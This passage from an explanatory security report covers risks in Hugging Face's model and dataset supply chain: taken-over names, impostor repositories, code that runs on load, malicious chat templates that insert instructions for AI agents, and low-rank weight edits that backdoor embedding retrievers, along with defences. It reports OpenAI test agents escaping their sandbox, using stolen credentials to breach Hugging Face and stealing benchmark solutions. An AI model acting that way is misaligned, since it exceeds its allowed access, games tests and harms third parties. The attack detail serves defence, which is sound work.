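Pinning a commit gives developers considerable protection, because the stranger's repository wouldn't contain the old commit and the download would fail instead of returning different files. Unit 42 also recommends keeping a checked copy in storage that the developer controls, which would prevent the failed download as well. It advises developers to search their code for old model names, including in comments and default settings.

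The researchers looked only at models. Datasets on Hugging Face also have an owner and a name, so someone else could presumably take over an abandoned corpus in the same way. This matters for the many copies of Wikipedia under small accounts, whose owners have not promised to keep them.

### Names that look official

An attacker can also register a new name that people mistake for an official one. 5stars217 (2024) pointed out in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that anybody could create a Hugging Face organisation under any unused name. An impostor could create one in a company's name, invite the company's engineers to join, and then read and change any models they uploaded there. 5stars217 called this the most effective way they had found to get malicious models in front of people.

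Even a well-known project may not own its obvious name on a hub, as Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, discovered in 2025. Kastner (2025) explained in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?* that he couldn't join the organisation called "debian" with his project address, and concluded that it had no link to debian.org. He created a temporary organisation called DebianOrg while he tried to claim the name. He reported no sign of malice, but an outsider looking for Debian's models would have had trouble telling which account was official.

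In May 2026, criminals spread malware through a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released the month before that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS published the repository under the same model name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The repository included instructions to run a script, which installed software that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers, according to The Hacker News (2026).

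The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reports that HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May and said the numbers were almost certainly inflated. The number of victims is therefore unknown. Because the hub counts file requests, a script can easily generate downloads, so a high count is poor evidence that a new repository is trustworthy. Hugging Face later disabled the repository.

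This method works only if a person chooses the wrong repository and, in this case, also runs the script. A program already set to download openai/privacy-filter would have been unaffected. Stolen tokens and abandoned names are more dangerous for existing systems, because those systems keep downloading from the name the developer already chose.

HiddenLayer found six more repositories related to the first, whose names referred to language models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. None of the seven was an embedding model or a retrieval corpus. Lasso Security and Unit 42 showed that they could have replaced other people's models, but neither reported that criminals had replaced an embedding model or corpus.

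That is some reassurance, but altered retrieval files would be harder to discover than the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer could examine what the malware did to a computer. Security software might not flag an embedding model that ranks one company's products too high, or a corpus with a few false sentences, as an attack.

### The company that runs the hub

Hugging Face's servers deliver the files, and the company decides which repositories to disable and how to handle abandoned names. A developer who pins a commit still relies on the hub to send the right files, unless they check them against a hash from elsewhere. Intruders could misuse this control over files and repositories if they gained enough access to the company's systems, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026.

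In October 2025 Hugging Face took over the Sentence Transformers project from a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It now maintains the software that many developers use to run all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most popular embedding model, and also operates the hub they download it from.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

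US Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department was still conducting antitrust reviews of NVIDIA's deals in late November, according to The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Such inquiries don't necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

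In its announcement, NVIDIA promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and wouldn't require NVIDIA's chips. It also said it was the largest contributor to the hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. NVIDIA would therefore own a hub where its embedding models compete with other publishers'. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) adds that NVIDIA would learn which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download.

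There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to interfere with other publishers' files. However, its announcement covers openness and choice of hardware, but not abandoned names or who inside the company could change a repository. Until the purchase closes, Hugging Face makes those decisions.

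## Can loading a model or dataset run someone else's code?

Some repository files can run commands on the computer that loads them, with all the permissions of the program that opens them. A server that builds an index can read the documents it indexes, and it often holds the passwords for the databases they came from. Someone who takes over a repository may therefore be able to steal a company's files as well as distort its search results.

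Loading a model or dataset can run someone else's code if the file's format mixes instructions with data, or if the software runs code named in a downloaded file. Plain text and plain numbers can't run code by themselves.

### Weights stored as instructions

PyTorch, the software researchers use to train most open models, has long saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. Some instructions call a function by name, which PyTorch needs to turn stored bytes back into tables of numbers. But an attacker can name a different function, such as one that starts another program, and Python will call it while loading the file. Hugging Face warns of this in its documentation, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

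Hugging Face checks uploaded pickles with several scanners. One, Picklescan, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs cites research by another security company, Checkmarx, which found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. ReversingLabs also found malicious models whose pickle files were broken partway through. Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so it runs malicious code near the start before reaching the damage, but Picklescan couldn't read the damaged files properly. According to heise online, the model the researchers examined looked like a test of the technique.

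Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has instead called only functions on an approved list when loading a file, unless the user turns this protection off. An attacker then has to find a harmful use for an approved function, which is much harder than finding a dangerous function that a list of banned ones has missed. Users of older versions can turn on the same protection, but a specially made file can get around it. PyTorch's maintainers disclosed this flaw in April 2025, having fixed it in 2.6, so users of older versions need to upgrade.

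Hugging Face's safetensors format removes the instructions altogether. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers, so the loader has no function to call. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader also rejects a file whose listed tables don't exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

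Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can contain Python code and configuration files, and the weights can still contain a backdoor. The format also helps only if publishers provide it and programs load it. BAAI's bge-m3, for example, came out in January 2024 with its weights in PyTorch's format. If a repository has both kinds of file, as all-MiniLM-L6-v2's does, Hugging Face's Transformers library normally chooses safetensors, but a program that requests the PyTorch file still gets a pickle.

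Loading a ready-made index can run someone else's code even when the model is safe. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, can save a vector index as two files, one of which is a pickle containing the passages. Since 2024, developers have had to set an option with "dangerous" in its name to load such an index. A developer who needs somebody else's vectors can avoid this risk by choosing a copy in Parquet, a table format that contains no instructions to run and is used by many datasets on Hugging Face.

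### Python files beside the weights

Transformers contains code for the common network designs. A publisher with a new design can put Python files in the repository and name them in its configuration file. Transformers downloads and runs those files only if the developer sets an option called trust_remote_code. Setting it lets whoever controls the repository run code on the machine that loads the model. If the download isn't pinned to a specific version, the code comes from whoever controls the repository at the time of the download.

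In November 2026, somebody used an AI agent to publish malicious models of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, which sells software-security tools. On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published a supposed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that contained a credential-stealing program and no real weights. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had included three ways to start the program: custom model code, pickle files and a chat template (the small script that formats a conversation for a language model).

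Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own computer, which became the first one compromised. The program posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers found them.

PyTorch's current default would have blocked the pickles, and the sandbox in which Transformers runs chat templates would have blocked the third route. On an up-to-date installation, only the custom code could still have run. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights and no pickle for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

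Few users of popular embedding models need to take this risk. Six of the eight models in the earlier download comparison, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, both BAAI models and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, use designs built into Transformers. The other two, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and NV-Embed-v2, came out in 2024 with instructions to turn on trust_remote_code. They account for about 3.4% of the eight models' combined downloads. The share of downloads that need the setting is probably lower, because Hugging Face can add a popular design to Transformers later, and some users run Nomic's model in other software that has its own code for it.

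Pinning is harder for models with custom code. Nomic put the code for its embedding model in a second repository, nomic-bert-2048, which the model's configuration file referred to. Pinning the model's commit would have fixed the weights and configuration but not the code, which Nomic could still change. Transformers has a separate setting for pinning the code, so developers have to know about both settings.

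### Code from a configuration file

A flaw in Transformers let an attacker run code even when `trust_remote_code` was off. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. The entry appeared on 24 May 2026, and Pluto Security described the flaw publicly on 4 June, according to VPN Central's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs*.

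Transformers reads a model's configuration file before it builds the network. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-4372*, the library copied every setting in that file into its own memory, including settings meant only for internal use. One internal setting determined which code the library used for attention, the step that relates a text's tokens to one another. An attacker could set it to the name of a repository, and Transformers would download and run code from that repository.

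Fetching the attacker's code depends on kernels, an optional addition to Transformers that supplies faster versions of common operations. An installation without kernels should therefore be unable to fetch the code. Transformers has supported kernels only since 2025, so the database's "all versions" probably includes many that an attacker couldn't have exploited this way, although upgrading is easier than working out which ones.

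Version 5.3.0 ignores the internal settings when they appear in a downloaded configuration file. Developers who can't upgrade could remove the kernels package, with some loss of speed, or load only configuration files they have checked.

The OSV database describes the attack on a program that loads a text generator. According to OSV, the victim only has to load the model normally and sees nothing unusual. The description doesn't mention embedding models, but they were probably exposed too, because the faulty code is in the class Transformers uses to build every model's configuration, and sentence-transformers loads most of its models through Transformers.

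A malicious repository could have run code even if its weights were in safetensors, it contained no pickle or Python files, and the user had left trust_remote_code off. Pinning would have helped only if the developer had pinned a safe version before someone took over the repository.

### From loading scripts to the July 2026 breach

Datasets used to carry code as well. A dataset repository could include a loading script, a Python program that fetched the raw files and arranged them into rows. Hugging Face's datasets library ran this script on the user's computer. The wiki_dpr dataset, a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages with precomputed vectors, came with one.

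Hugging Face removed dataset loading scripts in stages. From version 2.20, released in June 2024, its datasets library ran a script only if the user set trust_remote_code. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for the scripts completely. Someone with an older version can still run one by turning the option on.

The change protects people who download datasets, but a hub also has to read what its users upload, for instance to show a preview of the rows. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's own servers.

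OpenAI was testing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the models escaped their sealed environment through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions.

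Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing: a loader that ran remote code and a template injection. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in, and some template languages allow calculations inside the gaps. If a server fills in a stranger's template without restricting those calculations, the stranger may be able to run commands on the server. From the processing server, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend.

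*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July, gives a different account of the first weakness. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. The dataset used HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers in which a file can give the location of another file that holds its data. The loader followed that reference on Hugging Face's own server. It returned the contents of local files, including passwords, access tokens and the loader's source code, but only the template injection ran code.

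According to the later account, neither weakness was a loading script of the kind the datasets library had dropped a year earlier. A developer who reads only the first account could conclude that banning such scripts would have prevented the breach. The 16 July post still had the older description on 25 November.

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it published that post. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

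People who download models or corpora most need to know whether the agents changed any. In its first post, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the hub) and said it had verified that its own published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

The later timeline was more definite, with Hugging Face saying in a passage quoted by the blogger skybrian that the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets. It found that no other models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected, although the intruder had read some operational records connected with search queries. This narrowed the first account without reversing it, and Hugging Face has not reported any altered public files.

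The agents' apparent aim supports this conclusion. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says that Hugging Face reviewed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated 9 to 13 July, and concluded that they were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. Altering an embedding model wouldn't have helped them do that.

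But most of this evidence comes from the company that was attacked. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't establish that the agents lacked permission to publish them. OpenAI also said a model used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but The Hacker News noted in late July that neither company had explained how this fitted with the malicious dataset.

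A developer who recorded the cryptographic hashes of a model's files before 9 July can check part of the conclusion without relying on Hugging Face's logs, by comparing those hashes with the files on the hub today.

### Chat templates and embedding models

Some of the most publicised malware on Hugging Face in 2026 relied on chat templates. Before each reply, the software running a language model uses a chat template to combine the user's messages and any standing instructions into one text. Someone who changes the template can add instructions that the user never sees.

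Düzgün found five models that did this in a scan of Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. All five used GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers that stores the template in the same file as the weights. Three came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, their template inserted a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

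The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which had attached Windows spyware to the end of each file. Software that loads GGUF files never reads that part. The templates were harmless when the models appeared, but on 26 November the account changed them so that every reply began with a command for the user to copy. Running the command would extract and start the spyware. Pinning the first day's commit would have kept the harmless templates, although the spyware was already in the files.

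Loading any of the five models did nothing by itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A person or an agent still had to run the command or script.

An embedding model gives an attacker no such opportunity, because a vector can't show a user a command to copy or give an agent an order. Some embedding models based on language models include a chat template, but software that only computes vectors has no conversation to format. An attacker could attach a program to an embedding model in GGUF, but the program wouldn't run unless something else extracted and started it. A team that also downloads a language model to write its RAG system's answers has to check that model's template, even if its embedding model is safe.

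Chat templates can be more dangerous on some servers. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* describes CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in SGLang, a program that runs models for many users at once. A malicious template could run commands on the SGLang server without a user having to act on a model's reply. A retrieval system could be exposed through its reranker, the second model that reorders the results, because some rerankers are language models that need a template to combine the question and the passage.

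### Five malicious models or 51,700?

Two large scans of Hugging Face give very different impressions of how common malicious models are. Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The Next Web (2026) repeats these figures and says more than four million models were scanned, but Protect AI's own report counted 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Malspark, the project Düzgün wrote for, scanned more than twice as many repositories and reported five malicious ones.

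| | Protect AI, to April 2025 | Malspark, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for | Anything unsafe or suspicious | Malicious chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files |
| Scanned | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 3,273,389 repositories |
| Reported | 51,700 models | 5 repositories |
| Share | 1.2% of versions, or 3.7% if each model is a repository | 0.00015% of repositories |

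Protect AI's rate, using the higher of its two shares, is about 24,000 times Malspark's. Most of the difference comes from what each counted. Malspark counted only models it classified as deliberate attacks. A scanner can flag a pickle for calling an unusual function, even if the function is harmless in that model. Protect AI's total of 352,000 issues is even further from a count of attacks, because it found nearly seven issues for each model it flagged.

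An earlier JFrog scan, in 2024, found about 100 models that could do something dangerous when loaded. Most were demonstrations, and JFrog judged only 10 to be truly malicious, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. That 10% share can't be applied to Protect AI's figure because the two companies used different tests, but it suggests that counts of flagged models greatly overstate the number of attacks.

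Malspark's figure of 1 in 655,000, by contrast, understates the rate. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that only 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files. Among those, the rate was about 1 in 45,000. Malspark also examined 572,184 chat templates, but the methods Düzgün describes would not detect a malicious pickle or Python file.

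The scan also missed everything that Hugging Face had already removed, since a scan on a single day finds mainly malware that is new or has gone unnoticed. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before the scan. It had removed the fake Privacy Filter in May, the month HiddenLayer published *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a malicious pickle that stayed up for three days in March and had 108 downloads, though nobody else seems to have confirmed that case.

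The number of repositories is also a poor guide to a typical user's risk, because most downloads go to a few well-known models. Malspark's five models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads for the 3,000 most popular models in July, so the five would account for less than one download in a million even if all of theirs came within a month. But one successful imitation can change such an estimate substantially. The fake Privacy Filter's download count was 100 times the total for the five models, though it was almost certainly inflated.

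The malicious models that Malspark, JFrog and halaali198 found all posed as language models, perhaps because attackers prefer models that people try out on their own computers. These findings don't show how common malicious embedding models are, since Malspark's search for malicious templates would find nothing in a repository that has no template.

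## Can an embedding model's weights hide a backdoor?

An embedding model's weights file can't run a program if it contains only numbers, but those numbers determine which passages a retriever returns. Several groups of researchers have changed them so that a model returns passages they chose for certain questions and otherwise behaves almost normally.

A retriever can return only what is in the corpus, so most of these attacks also require the attacker to get text into the victim's corpus.

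### Teaching a model the wrong match

Contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart, reduces the loss ℓ = −log *P* for each text *a* with partner *b*. *P* is the fraction in the loss formula given earlier for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and *Pⱼ* is the same fraction for a rival *bⱼ*. The score *s* is again the cosine similarity multiplied by a constant. The derivatives of the loss give the force that training applies to each score:

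∂ℓ/∂*s*(*a*, *b*) = *P* − 1 for the partner, and ∂ℓ/∂*s*(*a*, *bⱼ*) = *Pⱼ* for each rival

Training moves each score opposite to the loss's derivative with respect to that score. This raises the partner's score in proportion to 1 − *P* and lowers each rival's in proportion to *Pⱼ*.

The formula doesn't depend on whether *b* answers *a*. Suppose an attacker pairs a question with an unrelated passage and enters the correct passage as the only rival. The question's cosine is at first 0.1 with the attacker's passage and 0.8 with the correct one. With a constant of 10, *P* is 0.0009, so training pulls the wrong passage closer and pushes the right one away almost as strongly as it can. Once the cosines reach 0.9 and 0.6, *P* is 0.95 and training has little further effect, because the model has learned the false match in the same way as it learns true ones.

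A model trained on that pair alone would make a poor backdoor, because every text passes through the same weights and the training would also move the vectors of other questions. Dai and colleagues trained a retriever directly to match questions with unrelated instructions. On the FEVER questions, the share of correct passages among its first 100 results fell by 77 percentage points, from 93.6%, which anyone who tried the model would have noticed. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the attacker's harder task of moving chosen inputs into a chosen region of the vector space while keeping accuracy high on everything else.

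### How DisarmRAG changes the weights

DisarmRAG, an attack developed by Dai and colleagues, alters a finished public embedding model. Language models often reject a planted falsehood if their instructions tell them to check what they retrieve, and the attack aims to overcome this. The attacker adds passages with a false answer to the corpus, along with an instruction to rely only on the retrieved text. That instruction is unrelated to the user's question, so an unaltered retriever would rarely return it, but the altered one returns it for the question the attacker chose.

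An embedding model's layers multiply their inputs by matrices, which are grids of trained numbers. DisarmRAG replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, where

Δ*W* = *UV*ᵀ

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, *U* has *m* rows, *V* has *n* rows, and both have only *r* columns. The number *r* limits the rank of the change, and a low-rank change is one where *r* is much smaller than *m* and *n*. In the simplest case, *r* = 1, *U* and *V* are single columns *u* and *v*. The layer's output for an input *x* then shifts by

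Δ*W x* = *u* (*v* · *x*)

The number *v* · *x* measures how far the input *x* points along *v*. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the input (0.6, 0.8) gives 1, and the output shifts by *u*. The input (0.8, −0.6) gives 0, and the output stays the same. An attacker who finds a *v* that points along the chosen text and is almost at right angles to most other texts can move the chosen text while barely moving the rest.

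The 1,536 numbers in *u* and *v* are enough to describe a rank-one change to a 768 × 768 matrix, and they amount to 0.26% of its 589,824 entries. A rank-8 change would take 12,288 numbers, or 2.1%. These ranks are only illustrations, because Dai and colleagues don't state the rank they used. However, even a rank-one change normally alters all 589,824 entries by small amounts, because each entry of Δ*W* is the product of a number from *u* and a number from *v*.

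A second neural network, the editor, produces *U* and *V*. Dai and colleagues trained it on 100 examples from public datasets, each with a target question, the planted instruction, another question and a harmless instruction. They used a contrastive loss that pulls the target question and the planted instruction together and pushes the other two texts away. To this they added λ times a penalty for moving the questions:

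*R* = (1 − cos(*q*, *q*′)) + (1 − cos(*n*, *n*′))

Here *q* and *q*′ are the target question's vectors before and after the edit, *n* and *n*′ are the other question's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nothing penalizes changes to the planted instruction's vector, so that vector moves the most. The edited model's recall on Natural Questions fell by about 1 point with the penalty and by 67 points without it.

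The paper describes the other question as similar to the target, but its example combines a question about a television series with one about photosynthesis, so it is unclear how well the training protects questions on the same subject as the target.

Preparing the editor for one target question took under six minutes, and applying the edit took about 2.5 seconds. Preparing the editor for 25 questions in one model took about 4.4 hours.

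### How well it works

Dai and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with two versions of Contriever, a retriever from Meta, and six language models. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's claim and left out the correct one, which is stricter than checking for the attacker's claim alone.

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 90%, but only six of the 36 combinations of retriever, question set and language model exceeded that, all of them on Natural Questions. The rates ranged from 65% to 94.75% and averaged about 82%.

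The altered weights account for only part of DisarmRAG's success. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, DisarmRAG succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 48% for the best attack that planted passages without editing the retriever. With the second version of Contriever on HotpotQA, the gap was smaller (83% compared with 67%). The difference was largest for models that reason before answering. DeepSeek R1 gave the attacker's answer in 95% of the Natural Questions tests with the edited retriever and at most 31% without it.

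Adding warnings to the language model's instructions didn't help much. When Dai and colleagues told four of the models to ignore any instructions inside retrieved text, the attack still succeeded at least 85% of the time. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such instructions.

These rates come from models with one backdoor each, because the researchers edited the model separately for each question. When they put 25 targets into one model, the success rate fell to 78% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 83% on MS MARCO. An attacker trying to influence answers about a single company or medicine might need only a few targets, but the tests don't show that one model could corrupt thousands of unrelated answers.

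### Editing the models people download

In June 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to 100 targets at once in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*. They edited their own copies of BAAI's bge-m3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, both widely downloaded. In the Qwen model, they changed 9.44 million weights, or 1.58% of the total.

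Their method calculates the edit directly instead of training an editor. For each target question, it calculates which direction the question's vector should move to get closer to the attacker's passages and farther from the correct ones. It then solves for one small change to the weights that produces all these movements. Two similar questions may need opposite changes, so the method puts them in separate groups and removes the parts of each group's edit that would undo another's. A second stage adjusts the edited weights until other questions return roughly the same results as before.

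Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of planted passages alone. The table shows the share of answers from Mistral-7B, an older language model, that contained the attacker's claim, with five planted passages for each target question.

| Question set | Nothing planted | Passages planted, original Qwen model | Passages planted, edited Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7% | 94% | 96% |
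| Natural Questions | 3% | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 3% | 47% | 93% |

On HotpotQA, the original retriever already returned nearly all the planted passages, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by editing it. On MS MARCO, it returned fewer than two of the five planted passages on average, and the edit nearly doubled the attacker's success. Editing the weights therefore helps an attacker most when the planted passages face strong competition from other text. These figures aren't comparable with DisarmRAG's, because Liu and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's claim as a success, and their language models were weaker.

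An attacker doesn't always need to plant passages in the corpus. Liu and colleagues point out that a shopping site could edit its own retriever to promote certain products, using descriptions already in its corpus. However, they inserted passages when they tested the final answers, so their results don't show how well the attack would work without them.

### Backdoors in code search and earlier attacks

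Programming assistants can retrieve existing code to use as an example when writing new code. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a code retriever to associate common words in programmers' requests with unusual names in code. They then put those names into code with known security flaws and added it to the collection the retriever searches. The planted code made up at most 0.05% of the collection, or roughly 11 of about 22,000 pieces.

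For 51.29% of the targeted requests, at least one flawed piece of code appeared in the first five results. More than 40% of the code that GPT-4o and DeepSeek then wrote for those requests was vulnerable. This backdoor covers far more requests than DisarmRAG's because it is triggered by a common word instead of one particular question. The main result assumes that the attacker knows everything in the collection, though Li and colleagues report similar success for an attacker who had to guess its contents from public code.

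In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) chose the matching and non-matching pairs used to train a model so that it mapped sentences containing a hidden trigger to a target vector. This worked 97.7% of the time. The figure measures whether the sentences were mapped to the target, not whether a retrieval system gave a false answer.

TrojanRAG, from 2024, trained a retriever to return the attacker's passages when a question contained a trigger phrase. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt it, it changed at most 65% of answers on Natural Questions. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so TrojanRAG's creators might have achieved a higher rate.

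The attacks differ in what the attacker has to control:

| Attack | Control over the model | Text needed in the victim's corpus | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Choice of training pairs | None, as the test concerned only vectors | A trigger in the text |
| TrojanRAG, 2024 | Training of the retriever | False passages | A trigger phrase in the question |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Fine-tuning of the retriever | A few pieces of flawed code | A common word in the request |
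| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | Finished weights | An instruction and several false passages | A chosen question, or a rewording of it |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Finished weights | The passages to promote, planted or already there | A chosen question |

In every case except perhaps the first, the attacker also has to persuade the victim to use the altered model, for instance by publishing it as an improved version. A clean retriever doesn't rule out a backdoor in the language model that writes the answers. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to leak retrieved documents without changing the retriever.

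### Could forum posts do it?

An attacker who could plant a backdoor through training text wouldn't need to publish a model, because the maker of a trusted model would collect the text, train on it, and publish the backdoored model.

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this. The attack altered only training data, with no access to the model's weights or the details of its training. In some training pairs, it introduced grammatical mistakes into both the question and its correct passage. The passages still answered the questions, so someone checking the pairs would have found poor grammar but no false matches. The model learned to place texts with such mistakes near one another. An ordinary user who then made a grammatical mistake in a question could receive an unrelated passage that the attacker had planted with similar mistakes.

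The abstract's figure of 0.048% is the share of planted passages in the corpus, not the share of altered training pairs. The corpus had 21 million Wikipedia passages, so about 10,000 were planted. Long and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can create the backdoor, but the attacker still had to plant passages in the corpus to use it.

They also found that training with hard negatives, as IBM does for its multilingual Granite models, made a retriever more susceptible. Training that improves retrieval doesn't necessarily make a model safer, though this finding doesn't show that Granite is vulnerable.

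Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which forum posts alone gave an embedding model a backdoor, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown. An attacker could create a complete training pair by writing both a comment and its reply on Reddit, but few such pairs would be used in training. Training all-MiniLM-L6-v2 used less than 9% of the available pairs. If every source had been sampled in proportion to its size, about 88 of 1,000 planted pairs would have been included, making up 0.00009% of the pairs used.

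Even that might be enough. In the test by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, altered images making up 0.00025% of a dataset were enough to give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. That is about three times the share in the Reddit calculation. But the model in that test matches images with captions, and the same share may not work for text. The attacker would also have to post before the trainers collected their data, without knowing which comments they would keep.

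### Would benchmark scores reveal a backdoor?

Benchmarks can expose a clumsy backdoor, such as the one that lowered a score on FEVER by 77 points. DisarmRAG's edits are much harder to detect. Dai and colleagues report a change of under 1% on BEIR, and most of their scores for a single backdoor stayed within one percentage point. But on FEVER, a score for how high the first correct passage ranks fell from 66% to 64%, and with GTE, an embedding model from Alibaba, recall on Natural Questions fell by 3.5 points. With 25 backdoors in Contriever, the worst drop was about 5 points, on HotpotQA.

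A team that saw a drop of one or two points would probably blame a difference in settings or file format. A higher score doesn't rule out a backdoor either. When Dai and colleagues trained the TrojanRAG backdoor on Natural Questions, one ranking score on that dataset rose from 33.3% to 40.5%, while scores on HotpotQA and MS MARCO fell, so a team that tested only on Natural Questions would have preferred the backdoored model.

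Liu and colleagues measured side effects by counting correct passages in the first five results for other questions. After their second stage, the average for the Qwen model on Natural Questions changed by 0.0024 passages per question, or one passage in about 400 questions. But the average stays the same if one question loses a correct passage and another gains one. Neither test includes the attacker's chosen questions, which a buyer cannot know.

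### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

If a repository is supposed to contain an unchanged copy of a model, comparing the copy's cryptographic hash with the original's would reveal any edit, however low its rank. The weight-by-weight comparison described earlier for converted files would show a DisarmRAG edit as small differences across whole matrices.

This comparison works only for a model that is supposed to be identical to the original. Dai and colleagues counted more than 355 fine-tuned versions of bge-m3, including one for Korean with over 85,000 downloads. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes the weights, so a mismatch doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model is safe. A low-rank difference doesn't show this either, because LoRA, a popular and efficient fine-tuning method, produces low-rank differences too.

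*Malice in Agentland* (2025) illustrates the difficulty in language models that carry out tasks. It tested a defence that subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and looks for unusual behaviour linked to the difference. The results depended heavily on which examples of normal use the defender supplied, and with one set the defence treated legitimate airline tasks as suspicious.

A developer with the original model could also embed every passage in the corpus with both models and read the passages whose vectors differ most, without guessing the attacker's question. DisarmRAG barely changes the questions' vectors but moves the planted instruction's, so that vector should change far more than those of ordinary passages. Dai and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison would miss an instruction planted later, and it would probably work less well against the edits by Liu and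 colleagues, which are designed to move the questions' vectors.

### Looking for traces in the weights

A defender who doesn't have the original weights has to look for something odd in the suspect ones. Some backdoors in language models leave traces in a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Dai and colleagues compared these values in an edited Contriever and two clean versions, assuming that the defender already knew which layers to examine. The summary figures matched to two decimal places. For example, the 32 strongest directions accounted for 20% of the total in all three models.

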